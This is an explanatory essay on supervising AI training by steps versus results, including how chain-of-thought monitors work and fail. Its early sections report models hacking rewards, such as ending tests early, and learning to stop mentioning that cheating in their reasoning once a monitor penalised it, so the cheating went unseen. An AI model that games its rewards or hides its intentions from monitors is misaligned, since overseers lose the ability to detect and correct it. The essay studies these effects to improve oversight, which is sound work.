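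A language model writes its chain of thought a word or so at a time, and each new word depends on what it has already written. On a hard problem, it can use the text to hold intermediate results, as a person uses scratch paper, so a supervisor can learn something from reading it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring the chain of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that some misbehavior will go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor may be fragile. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and final outputs.

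A model's written reasoning has gaps even when nobody penalizes what it contains. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers put hints about the answer in their questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

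The chain of thought is also part of the model's output, produced by the same weights as the answer. A reward can therefore make particular sentences in it more or less likely, whether or not the behavior they describe changes. Suppose a coding model earns 1 point when its program passes some tests. Honest attempts pass 40% of the time, and attempts that cheat always pass. A monitor deducts half a point if the reasoning mentions cheating.

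| What the model does | Average reward without the monitor | Average reward with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Writes an honest program | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A deduction of 2 points would make open cheating score lower than honesty, but silent cheating would still earn the most, because the deduction never applies to it. No penalty on the text alone can change that. Such a penalty may still reduce cheating if the model can't work out how to cheat without writing about it, or if it cheats silently so rarely that training has little to reinforce.

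### A weaker model as the monitor

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a weaker model to read a stronger model's reasoning during training. One of the stronger model's tricks was to end the tests of its work early so that the work appeared to pass. Naru News reports that a monitor that saw only the model's actions caught this trick 60% of the time, while one that also read the reasoning caught it 95% of the time. The monitor could be less capable than the model it watched because the intention was often explicit in the reasoning.

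The researchers then trained another model with a penalty for reasoning that the monitor flagged. The model cheated less but did not stop, and it no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning. This made the monitor much less useful, because a developer with no other evidence would have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google came across a similar effect when it accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning during a training run, which Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google analyzed it afterward to estimate the effects of training on the chain of thought.

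During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so counting those words would have wrongly suggested a great improvement.

If the 26% increase is a fair measure of hacking as a whole, these figures give a rough idea of what a monitor would have missed. For every 100 hacks at the beginning of the run, the numbers would be:

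| | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Silent hacks became about four times as common. The number of hacks that the model mentioned fell by only a tenth, while hacking-related words fell by 61%. The two drops can differ because a model can write about a hack at length or in a single phrase, and can discuss a hack that it never carries out. Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so its reasoning was still worth reading, but it had become a poor guide to whether hacking was increasing or decreasing.

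In a similar run, after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but it is not evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking, which may have come from the model learning what earned reward.

This result comes from one small run, and other models might react differently. Cheng notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling the content of their reasoning when asked to, which might also make them quicker to change it under a penalty. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

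### Accidents without measurable damage

OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar mistakes in training models they later released. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

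OpenAI built a system to search its past training runs for this problem and found that, in some runs, the models that graded attempts had been able to see the reasoning by mistake. OpenAI investigated and found no clear damage. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the evidence. Seeing the reasoning had made no easily measurable difference to the grades. OpenAI's measure of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect what a model is doing) had also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For one of the models, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and again found no effect on monitorability.

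The reviewer, who works at an organization that studies risks from misaligned AI, mostly agreed with OpenAI. In the reviewer's view, the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. It could rule out a large effect but not a rare and important one. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose the model's reasoning mentioned a desire for power in one in a thousand of those attempts, and the grader marked down only the ones that mentioned it. The model might learn to stop mentioning it, and the monitorability score would hardly change. The reviewer saw perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed mentions of such goals or of other worrying things.

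These accidents do not contradict Google's result. A grader that can see the reasoning does harm only if the reasoning changes the grade, and in OpenAI's case it seems to have mostly had no effect. Google's run penalized shortcuts, so the penalty would catch reasoning that openly discussed them.

### Rewarding sound steps and punishing suspicious ones

Process supervision in mathematics also grades written reasoning, and the studies of it did not report this kind of concealment. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, offer an explanation. They divide the total reward into two parts:

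$$R = R_{\text{output}} + R_{\text{reasoning}}.$$

The first part depends only on the final output, so it affects whatever computation produces that output, while the second depends only on the text of the reasoning and affects what the model writes there. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that the reasoning stays informative unless the two parts conflict.

A reward for the reasoning text conflicts with the reward for the output when no text that scores well could also describe the computation that earns the output reward. If cheating is the best way to pass the tests and the monitor penalizes any mention of cheating, an accurate account of the computation will always lose points. If the text is instead rewarded for being in capital letters, the model can describe its cheating in capitals without losing reward. Kaufmann and colleagues call such rewards orthogonal. Their last category, aligned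 rewards, includes process supervision that favors logically sound steps. To write a sound derivation, the model has to do much of the computation that leads to a right answer, so the text and the computation improve together.

The researchers tested these predictions on two tasks. In one, the model wrote code and the monitor looked for reasoning about inserting a backdoor, a hidden way into a program. In the other, the model tracked a series of coin flips and gave the final state. Penalizing length conflicted with this task because it made the reasoning too abbreviated to follow. In both tasks, monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under orthogonal and aligned ones. The theory also predicts that aligned rewards make reasoning more informative, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they do no harm.

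Conflicting rewards were also much harder for the models to learn from. Kaufmann and colleagues think this is because language models start with a strong tendency to write out the important steps, which only strong pressure overcomes. That may be why some earlier experiments found no damage, and it fits with OpenAI's accident appearing harmless.

Kaufmann and colleagues' theory suggests that step grading is safe only if the grader can recognize a good step. Suppose a strong model solves a problem by a method its grader does not understand, and the grader marks those steps as wrong. The model still earns the output reward by using the method, but it scores better if it also writes out a more familiar derivation. The reward meant to favor sound reasoning would then conflict with the output reward, even though the model had done nothing suspicious. This is the most important case when a model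 knows more than its supervisor, but Kaufmann and colleagues did not test it.

A developer can also reward reasoning for being informative, without judging whether it is correct or suspicious. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, do this with mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning $C$ reduces uncertainty about the model's output $Y$:

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C).$$

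Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If a model gives a harmful reply half the time and its reasoning always reveals which kind of reply is coming, the reasoning provides 1 bit of information. The reasoning provides no information if the model writes the same paragraph every time.

Bakker and Anwar's team tried this reward on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The method also made unsafe replies easier to predict from the reasoning of models without this problem. It needs no monitor or labels, so it creates no incentive to satisfy a particular monitor. But reasoning can predict an answer well without explaining how the model reached it, so a high score does not guarantee a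 full explanation.

Rewards for outcomes can make a model's reasoning less informative even when the reasoning itself is not penalized. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compares pairs of initially identical models, one trained on the true reward for a task and the other on a flawed version that it could exploit. On average across the experiments, a monitor flagged only 18% of the attempts in which a model was hacking its reward. The researchers made the reasoning more informative by adding a guess about what the reward measured to the model's training inputs, which did not require knowing the flaw in advance.

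Penalties on a model's final answer may also spill over into its reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, tests this by penalizing a model for using the word "detector" in its answer and then checking whether the word becomes rarer in its reasoning. Redwood Research reports that experiments have shown this spillover, and considers it plausible that the spillover affects OpenAI's models more than the accidental grading did. Redwood therefore thinks that focusing too much on keeping rewards away from the reasoning would be a mistake.

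### Is this an expertise reversal?

The experiments on written reasoning varied the reward but not the model's ability, so they do not show whether penalties do more harm as a model becomes more capable. The conflict between rewards can also arise at any level of skill, since even a fairly weak model can learn to leave out a sentence that lowers its score.

Ability could still matter, because a stronger model depends less on writing things down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the institute's estimate that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems without visible reasoning that take strong students about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best model tested before it. OpenAI's *What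 affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to pretraining, since models that predict text better also reason better without writing it out. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

A penalty might therefore stop a weak model from cheating, because the model cannot cheat without writing out its plan, but only stop a strong model from mentioning that it cheats. Testing for this reversal would require applying the same penalty to a series of increasingly capable models and counting how often each one cheats and how often it mentions cheating.

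The supervisor's ability to judge solutions matters at least as much. Google had a way to recognize hacks in the solutions themselves, so it could discover that silent hacking had increased. A supervisor who cannot judge the solutions has to rely on what the model writes, and would see mentions of hacking fall whether the model had stopped hacking or had only stopped writing about it.

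## What decides whether process supervision helps or harms

In all seven cases, step-by-step help or supervision could harm someone. The harms differed in kind, and not all of them occurred because the learner had surpassed its supervisor.

| Case | Who supervises | What they supply or judge | Does the learner exceed them? | Can anyone check the result? | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
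| Trade apprentices | Instructors | Worked examples and explanations | No | Yes, with a test | Some learning |
| Written instructions | Developers | Rules and procedures | On some tasks | Usually, with tests | Some accuracy, when a rule was wrong |
| Go | Human players, through recorded games | Each move | Yes | Yes, by the rules | Some playing strength |
| Step grading in mathematics | People or trained graders | Each step | Not clearly | Yes, with an answer key | Accuracy, when a solver exploited its grader |
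| Weak-to-strong training | A smaller model | Final answers | Yes | Only by the researchers | Some of the strong model's ability |
| MONA | A model or a program | Each action | Not in the experiments | Partly | Good plans the supervisor cannot foresee |
| Penalties on reasoning | A monitor | Written reasoning | In OpenAI's study | Yes, from the solutions | Information about cheating |

The apprentices never knew more than their instructors, but explanations they no longer needed still held them back. Most of the large models trained on a smaller model's labels surpassed their supervisor and still learned from it. The gap in ability seems to matter less than what happens when learner and supervisor disagree. In Go, the result of the game shows which was right. When a model trains only on weak labels, the supervisor's label counts as correct in every disagreement, even when the learner was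 right.

### How a good grader's objections become mostly wrong

An invented example shows why disagreements become a problem as the learner improves. Suppose a grader correctly judges 95% of right steps and 95% of wrong ones. A learner that gets 20% of its steps wrong makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 steps. The grader objects to 190 of them, and also to 40 of the 800 correct steps, so about 83% of its objections are right.

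Now suppose the learner improves until it gets only 1% of its steps wrong. Of its next 1,000 steps, 10 are wrong and 990 are correct. The grader objects to nine or ten of the wrong steps and to about 50 of the correct ones, so only about 16% of its objections are right, even though it grades as well as before.

In general, if the learner gets a share $e$ of its steps wrong and the grader judges a share $g$ correctly, the share of objections that are right is

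$$\frac{eg}{eg + (1-e)(1-g)}.$$

This equals one half when the learner and the grader make mistakes equally often, here at 5%. Beyond that point, most objections are false.

False objections affect long solutions most. A flawless solution of 10 steps draws at least one false objection 40% of the time, and a flawless solution of 100 steps more than 99% of the time. If the grader accepts a solution only when it accepts every step, it accepts the flawless 100-step solution about 0.6% of the time. It accepts a 10-step solution with one mistake about 3% of the time, roughly five times as often.

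The harm in training depends on whether the grader's mistakes follow a pattern. If the grader errs at random on 5% of steps, correct steps still earn good marks far more often than wrong ones, so training on many attempts will favor correct steps, though more slowly than with a perfect grader. If the grader always rejects the same valid but unfamiliar method, the learner will give up that method no matter how many attempts it makes.

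A grader can improve a stronger learner's work even when most of the grader's objections are wrong. Suppose each step is a choice between two options, and the learner knows when it is unsure. It is unsure on 2% of steps and gets 40% of those wrong. It gets 0.2% of the rest wrong, for an overall error rate of about 1%. The grader is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the learner's.

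| Whose choice counts | Wrong steps |
|---|---|
| Always the learner's | 1.0% |
| Always the grader's | 5.0% |
| The grader's when the learner is unsure, otherwise the learner's | 0.3% |

On the steps where the learner is unsure, about 93% of the grader's objections are right. So although the learner makes a fifth as many mistakes as the grader, it can remove most of its own by accepting the grader's objections on those steps. Supervision causes harm when it gives the grader's judgment too much weight.

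The gain from process supervision depends on the grader and the solver making different mistakes. If both get the same steps wrong, the grader approves errors it should catch. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* that an imperfect grader can still keep a solver from taking shortcuts, provided the two do not fail in the same way. They did not test this, and it may be optimistic, since a step that is hard for a strong model is probably hard for a weaker one too.

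### Step rewards that leave the best strategy unchanged

Even accurate step rewards can do harm if they reward some other behavior more than doing the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows when this can happen in reward shaping, where a trainer adds rewards along the way to help a learner find a distant goal.

In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) illustrates the danger with a bicycle that is a few moves away from a goal worth 100 points and loses 1 point for every move. A trainer adds 3 points for each move toward the goal, so a move forward now gains 2 points and a move back loses 1. Riding forward and back therefore gains 1 point per round trip, and the bicycle can collect points forever without reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm saw something similar in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving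 toward a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles around its starting point.

The remedy is to give every situation a score, called its potential, and to reward only changes in the score. If a step leads from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, the extra reward is

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the potential and $\gamma$ again sets how much later rewards count. If each position closer to the goal has a potential 3 points higher, and $\gamma$ is 1, a move forward gains 3 points and a move back loses 3. A round trip then costs 2 points, as it did before the trainer intervened. The extra rewards along any route add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, so no route between the same two points gains an advantage.

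Suppose a trainer gives each state of a task a score, called its potential, and rewards each step by the change in potential, after any discounting. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding these rewards never changes which strategy is best, however poorly the trainer chose the potentials. They also proved that any other form of added reward can change it, unless one assumes more about the task. A point for every correct step in a proof is not a change in potential, because a solver can earn more by writing more correct steps.

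The progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues come much closer. They credit a solver with the change in a weaker model's chance of success, which makes that chance the potential. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that such rewards preserve the best strategy whichever model supplies the chances. But in a task they constructed, using the chance itself as the reward led to a strategy that fell short of the best by at least a third of the largest possible reward.

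The table shows how this can happen, with invented averages over many problems. The weaker model's chance of success is 0.3 at the start.

| Method | Chance after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, always works | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Familiar, works 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

Rewarding a solver at each step for the weaker model's chance of success favors the familiar method, because that method reaches a fairly good position early and is rewarded for it three times. If the reward is instead the change in that chance, the method that always works scores higher. Its first step lowers the total by 0.1, because the weaker model can't make use of that step, but the later steps add more than that.

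This offset requires later rewards to count toward earlier steps, which MONA prevents because its designers do not trust the final reward. Reward shaping does not protect against a bad final reward. If cheating on a test earns the most reward, it still does after a trainer adds shaping rewards of the safe form.

Poor potentials can still slow learning by drawing the learner toward the wrong things at first. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* covers learners that keep estimates of how much reward each action will bring. It shows that a learner given the extra rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't get them but has the potentials built into its starting estimates. The trainer's opinion therefore affects only where the learner starts, and experience can correct it. A constant penalty for departing from the teacher's choices continues to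 influence the learner however much experience it gains, and in DeepMind's virtual worlds it kept students near their teacher's level.

### Learning from a teacher and from results

A learner can also combine a teacher's help with its own results. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) tested this on tasks that require a series of choices, including dependency parsing, or working out which word each word in a sentence depends on.

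The learner reaches each choice through its own earlier choices. It tries every possible next move and completes the sentence from each one, following the teacher half the time and its own current policy the other half. Training favors the moves that led to the fewest errors in the finished sentence.

Chang and colleagues compared this with letting only the teacher, or only the learner, complete the sentence. The best teacher always chose the move that led to the best result still available. The mediocre one did so in obvious cases and otherwise moved arbitrarily, and the bad one always moved arbitrarily. The table shows the percentage of words that the trained learner connected correctly.

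| Teacher | Teacher completes | Either completes | Learner completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Mediocre | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

If only the teacher completes the sentence, the learner finds out which moves work for the teacher. A bad teacher fails to make use of good positions, so the learner never discovers that they are good. Mixing the teacher's completions with the learner's own did almost no harm when the teacher was excellent and prevented most of the damage when the teacher was bad.

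The teacher plays no part in the last column, so its differences of up to 0.7 points roughly show how much results vary for other reasons. The mixture beat those scores by about 2 points even with the bad teacher. Perhaps that teacher's arbitrary moves exposed the learner to a wider range of endings, though the paper does not test this.

The mixture's score also depended on who made the earlier choices. It fell from 89.4 to 65.4 when the bad teacher made them, presumably because the learner practiced in positions it would not reach on its own.

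Chang and colleagues prove that, with enough training, a suitable learner either does about as well as its teacher and could gain little by changing any single choice, or already does much better than its teacher. But it can take extremely long to reach a point where no single change would help. In the worst case, the number of updates needed doubles with every additional choice in the task.

The method needs an answer key so that the learner can count the errors in each finished sentence. A weak teacher does little damage here because the learner can compare the teacher's advice with results. Human moves did little damage to AlphaGo for the same reason.

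### When final results are enough

If someone can check results, a supervisor might not need to judge the steps. Researchers disagree widely about this, mainly because they start from different assumptions.

Jia and colleagues consider a learner that works from a fixed collection of past attempts, each with only a total score. Their method searches for step rewards that add up to the right total for each attempt, then trains on those as if a supervisor had supplied them. When it estimates how good a strategy is, its error is at most about

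$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward rules, and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails. $C$ measures coverage. If $C$ is 5, the strategy takes each action in each situation at most five times as often as the past attempts did. With $C$ fixed, a task twice as long needs about eight times as many attempts, which is a substantial increase but far slower than exponential growth.

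Totals reveal a surprising amount about individual steps if many attempts pass through the same situation by different routes. A step reward that is too high can offset one that is too low in a single attempt, but the errors will show up in another. Jia and colleagues conclude that where step labels do better in practice, the cause is probably the training methods rather than a lack of information in the results.

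Their condition is reasonable for a maze, where different routes meet. It is much harder to satisfy for a language model, whose situation is the whole text so far. Two solutions that begin differently never reach the same situation afterward, so $C$ has to be based on a comparison of whole solutions. If a new strategy is 10% more likely than the old one to produce each of 100 words, it is $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000, times as likely to produce the whole passage. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage reduces to this comparison when a model writes one token at a time.

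Emadi avoids part of this problem by grouping texts with the same meaning, so that differently worded solutions can meet. But when different situations lead to the same next one, the result reveals less about which of them came before. This is why the evidence fades by a factor $\eta$ per step. With $n$ attempts, results can help to judge only steps within about

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

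steps of the end, where $\Delta^2$ measures how much a good and a bad version of the step differ immediately afterward. With a million attempts, $\Delta^2$ at 0.1 and $\eta$ at 0.9, this critical horizon is about 110 steps. At an $\eta$ of 0.7, it is only 32. Doubling the number of attempts adds fewer than seven steps even in the better case. Repeated attempts from the same starting point help less than their number suggests, because their results tend to agree. If the correlation between them is 0.1, no number of attempts is worth more than ten independent ones.

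Emadi points out that Jia and colleagues' result does not apply here, because $C$ grows exponentially with the length of the task. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the related case of learners that gather their own attempts as they go, instead of starting with a collection. It gives a method that can learn from total scores alone under certain coverage conditions, but also proves that the gap between learning from total scores and learning from step rewards can be exponential.

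Fading evidence sometimes does little harm. If a good and a bad early step lead to almost the same chance of success, a learner whose only goal is success loses little by confusing them. Confusing them does more harm when the step matters for its own sake, for example because it breaks a law.

The amount of information in a result also depends on the learner. In a 20-step task where a single bad step ruins the result, a solution with a bad first step always fails, while one with a sound first step succeeds if the other 19 steps are sound too. The table combines this task with the earlier grader, who judges 95% of steps correctly.

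| Learner's mistakes per step | Grader's objections that are right | Success after a sound first step |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 50% | 38% |
| 1% | 16% | 83% |

A weak learner fails almost every attempt, however good its first step, so the grader's judgment of that step is more informative than the result. Once the learner is strong, results distinguish good first steps from bad ones very clearly, and most of the grader's objections are false. The better choice can therefore switch from grading steps to grading results as the learner improves, even if the grader gets no worse. This fits the history of mathematics training, where DeepSeek's model learned from final answers once it could reach some of them. But grading results works only if somebody can check them.

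### Fewer examples and fewer shortcuts

Other work finds that step labels have a smaller than exponential advantage, or one that has little to do with the amount of data. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), estimates that for solutions with $n$ steps, a grader trained on final answers needs about $n/\ln n$ times as many labeled solutions as one trained on step labels, which is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. The estimate assumes that different solvers can reach the same answers by different reasoning, since otherwise step labels would add nothing.

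For the MATH problems, whose solutions average 14.3 steps, the predicted ratio was 5.4 and the measured ratio was 4.8. The measurement is better evidence than the theorem as the thesis states it, because the two error bounds given there shrink at nearly the same rate and do not imply the ratio by themselves. Guo also estimates that if a share $q$ of the step labels is wrong at random, the advantage is multiplied by $(1-2q)^2$. For 20-step solutions, it falls from 6.7 to about 5.4 when 5% of the labels are wrong, and to 2.4 when 20% are.

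Chen and colleagues argue that more data may not help outcome supervision at all. Suppose a shortcut, such as applying a familiar rule from memory, gives the right answer to every training problem. Outcome supervision rewards the shortcut and real reasoning equally, so training will favor whichever is easier to learn. Step rewards can favor real reasoning if the shortcut fails to produce valid intermediate steps.

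To test this, the researchers changed the rules of arithmetic in 472 problems. For example, if addition comes before multiplication, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. The researchers compared models trained with outcome supervision to models trained with process supervision.

| Model | Training | Ordinary problems | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | Outcome | 68.0% | 38.1% |
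| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | Process | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Outcome | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Process | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Outcome | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Process | 47.8% | 36.8% |

Step rewards added only 1 or 2 points on ordinary problems, so testing on those alone would have missed nearly all of their benefit. On the changed problems, they added 21 points for the smaller Qwen model and 30 for the larger one. The more capable model gained more, the opposite of an expertise reversal. However, both models are small by current standards, and Chen and colleagues caution that real shortcuts are often subtler than remembering the usual order of operations.

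These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Jia and colleagues assume that past attempts cover the situations that matter, but in Emadi's model, long reasoning tasks often lack this coverage. Guo's ratio grows more slowly than the solution's length, so it fits within the modest gap that Jia and colleagues allow. Chen and colleagues study a different failure, in which results are plentiful but reward two kinds of reasoning equally.

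None of this theory describes a supervisor who falls further behind as the learner improves. In it, the step labels are either correct or wrong in ways unrelated to the learner's ability. The theory therefore estimates how much good step labels help, but does not establish whether a less capable supervisor could provide them.

### Where the human analogy holds and where it fails

The comparison with human learners works best for help that has become redundant, such as telling a reasoning model to think step by step. It also works for help that conflicts with better knowledge, such as GPT-5's rule against common sense or a grader's objection to a valid but unfamiliar method. DeepMind's virtual-world agents most resemble the apprentices overall, because the same teacher helped them early and held them back later.

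Supervision harms human learners and AI systems for mostly different reasons, since the AI cases show only slight signs of the burden that cognitive load theory describes. It harmed AI systems mainly when it was wrong, carried too much weight, or rewarded something other than the goal. In Klassen's bicycle example, each reward is accurate, but supervision still does harm because the system can earn the reward repeatedly. The apprentices did not have this problem, because their worked examples did not reward them for anything.

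Motivation also carries over poorly from students to AI models. Students may put in less effort when a teacher keeps telling them what they already know. The AI studies do not show models losing interest in this way, and their results make sense without it. A model that hides its cheating from a monitor is responding to a reward and may be working as hard as before.

The most important difference is still that the instructors knew more than their apprentices. The instructors' explanations remained true even after they stopped being useful. A supervisor who knows less than the learner may mark the learner's best steps as mistakes.

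## Designing oversight for models that exceed their supervisors

To find out whether a supervisor's feedback on each step has started to do harm, a developer has to compare models trained with and without it and count the errors the supervisor misses.

### Testing for a reversal

The test could use three models of increasing strength from one family, all with the same supervisor. Researchers would train two copies of each model on the same tasks. Both copies would learn from final results, and one would also learn from the supervisor's judgment of each step. The tasks would need reliable answers that the supervisor never sees.

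The researchers would then give both copies new tasks and measure how often the work is correct and how often the supervisor accepts work with a serious error in it. Counting accepted errors requires experts or material with known errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides such material from medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. Experts confirmed which solutions were correct and, for most of the flawed ones, what was wrong. Some models are much better than others at finding these errors, so a weaker model can serve as the supervisor.

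The table shows invented results, with three possible outcomes for the strong model. Accepted errors are a share of all solutions.

| Solver | Correct, results only | Correct, with step feedback | Accepted errors, results only | Accepted errors, with step feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 42% | 15% | 8% |
| Middle | 60% | 64% | 10% | 6% |
| Strong, outcome A | 85% | 82% | 3% | 3% |
| Strong, outcome B | 85% | 82% | 7% | 2% |
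| Strong, outcome C | 85% | 85% | 3% | 8% |

Outcome A would justify fading the feedback, because the feedback lowers accuracy by three points and does not reduce the number of errors the supervisor accepts. In outcome B, the feedback lowers accuracy by the same amount, but more than three times as many errors get past the supervisor without it, so removing it would be a mistake unless some other check caught them. In outcome C, the feedback has probably taught the model to write errors that the supervisor finds convincing, but a developer who measured only accuracy would see no reason to stop using it.

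Before acting on outcome A, the researchers should also train a third copy whose step feedback fades out partway through training, because a temporary teacher usually worked best in DeepMind's virtual worlds.

If each copy is tested on separate problems, the test would need about 2,400 problems per copy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a score of 85% from one of 82%. The researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, because two runs of the same method can differ by more than three points.

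Such a test also requires known answers, but step feedback matters most when nobody has them. A developer would have to assume that a supervisor who falls behind in mathematics at a certain point falls behind at a similar point in other fields, such as policy advice, and that assumption may be wrong. The developer would also have to repeat the test for later models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of oversight in four games, in which every method became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

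### Supervising fewer and better-chosen points

A grader that wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps would object to almost every flawless solution of 100 steps. If it judged only the five main decisions in each solution, with the same error rate, it would object to about 23% of the flawless ones. Supervising fewer points therefore reduces the damage a weak supervisor can do as long as someone can choose the right points.

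In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of choosing. Their agent, which ran on the language model GLM-5.3, had ten hours and one computer chip to train a small model for a given task. To improve the agent, they collected records of 350 complete training experiments and trained it to imitate them. All the experiments had ended well, but the records contained bad decisions, such as a script that left out part of the plan.

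The researchers had GLM-5.3 identify each decision and judge the reasoning behind it, the choice itself and how the agent carried it out. A decision could span several messages. The agent still read the whole record during training, but it learned to imitate a message only if every decision connected with it had passed.

| What the agent learned to imitate | Share of the text | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
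| Nothing (original agent) | 0% | 36.56 |
| Everything | 100% | 45.61 |
| Everything except messages with failed commands | 89% | 45.12 |
| The most important steps | 77% | 43.21 |
| Messages whose decisions all passed | 75% | 48.24 |

Selecting steps by importance gave a worse result than imitating everything. An important step can be a bad one, which an agent should especially avoid copying. The best method kept three quarters of the text, rather than a few key moments, and removed the parts connected with doubtful decisions and the messages that involved no decision.

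The advantage over full imitation was only 2.63 points, and the researchers trained and tested each version once. They ran the original agent three times on each task, and its score for teaching a model to write well ranged from 26 to 53. That range alone would move the overall score by 2.6 points. But the best method did better than full imitation on all six tasks, which would be unlikely if the two were equal, though one of the tasks, HumanEval, overlapped with the training material.

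The experiment is stronger evidence for selective supervision than for supervision by a weaker model. GLM-5.3 was both supervisor and learner, and it judged decisions in records of successful work. A weaker supervisor might reject the best decisions because they looked odd, and judging a few large decisions can be harder than judging many small steps.

### Checkers that need not match the solver

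A proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, can check the steps of a solver far more capable than itself. The best known is Lean, in which a theorem is a function that takes proofs of its assumptions and returns a proof of its conclusion. For example, one theorem states that the square of every even number is even. To apply it to 6, a proof must supply the number 6 and a proof that 6 is even. A fairly small part of Lean, called the kernel, compares what the theorem requires with what the proof supplies. If they match, the kernel accepts that 36 is even. If the proof shows only that 6 is divisible by 3, the kernel rejects the step. It checks every step this way, down to the axioms, the few statements that Lean accepts without proof.

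The kernel accepts any valid method that the solver writes out in full, including one that a human grader might reject. Its check doesn't depend on whether a step is a good idea or looks familiar.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the agents took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Before work began on a smaller theorem, other agents usually checked that its statement was true, which caught several false ones early.

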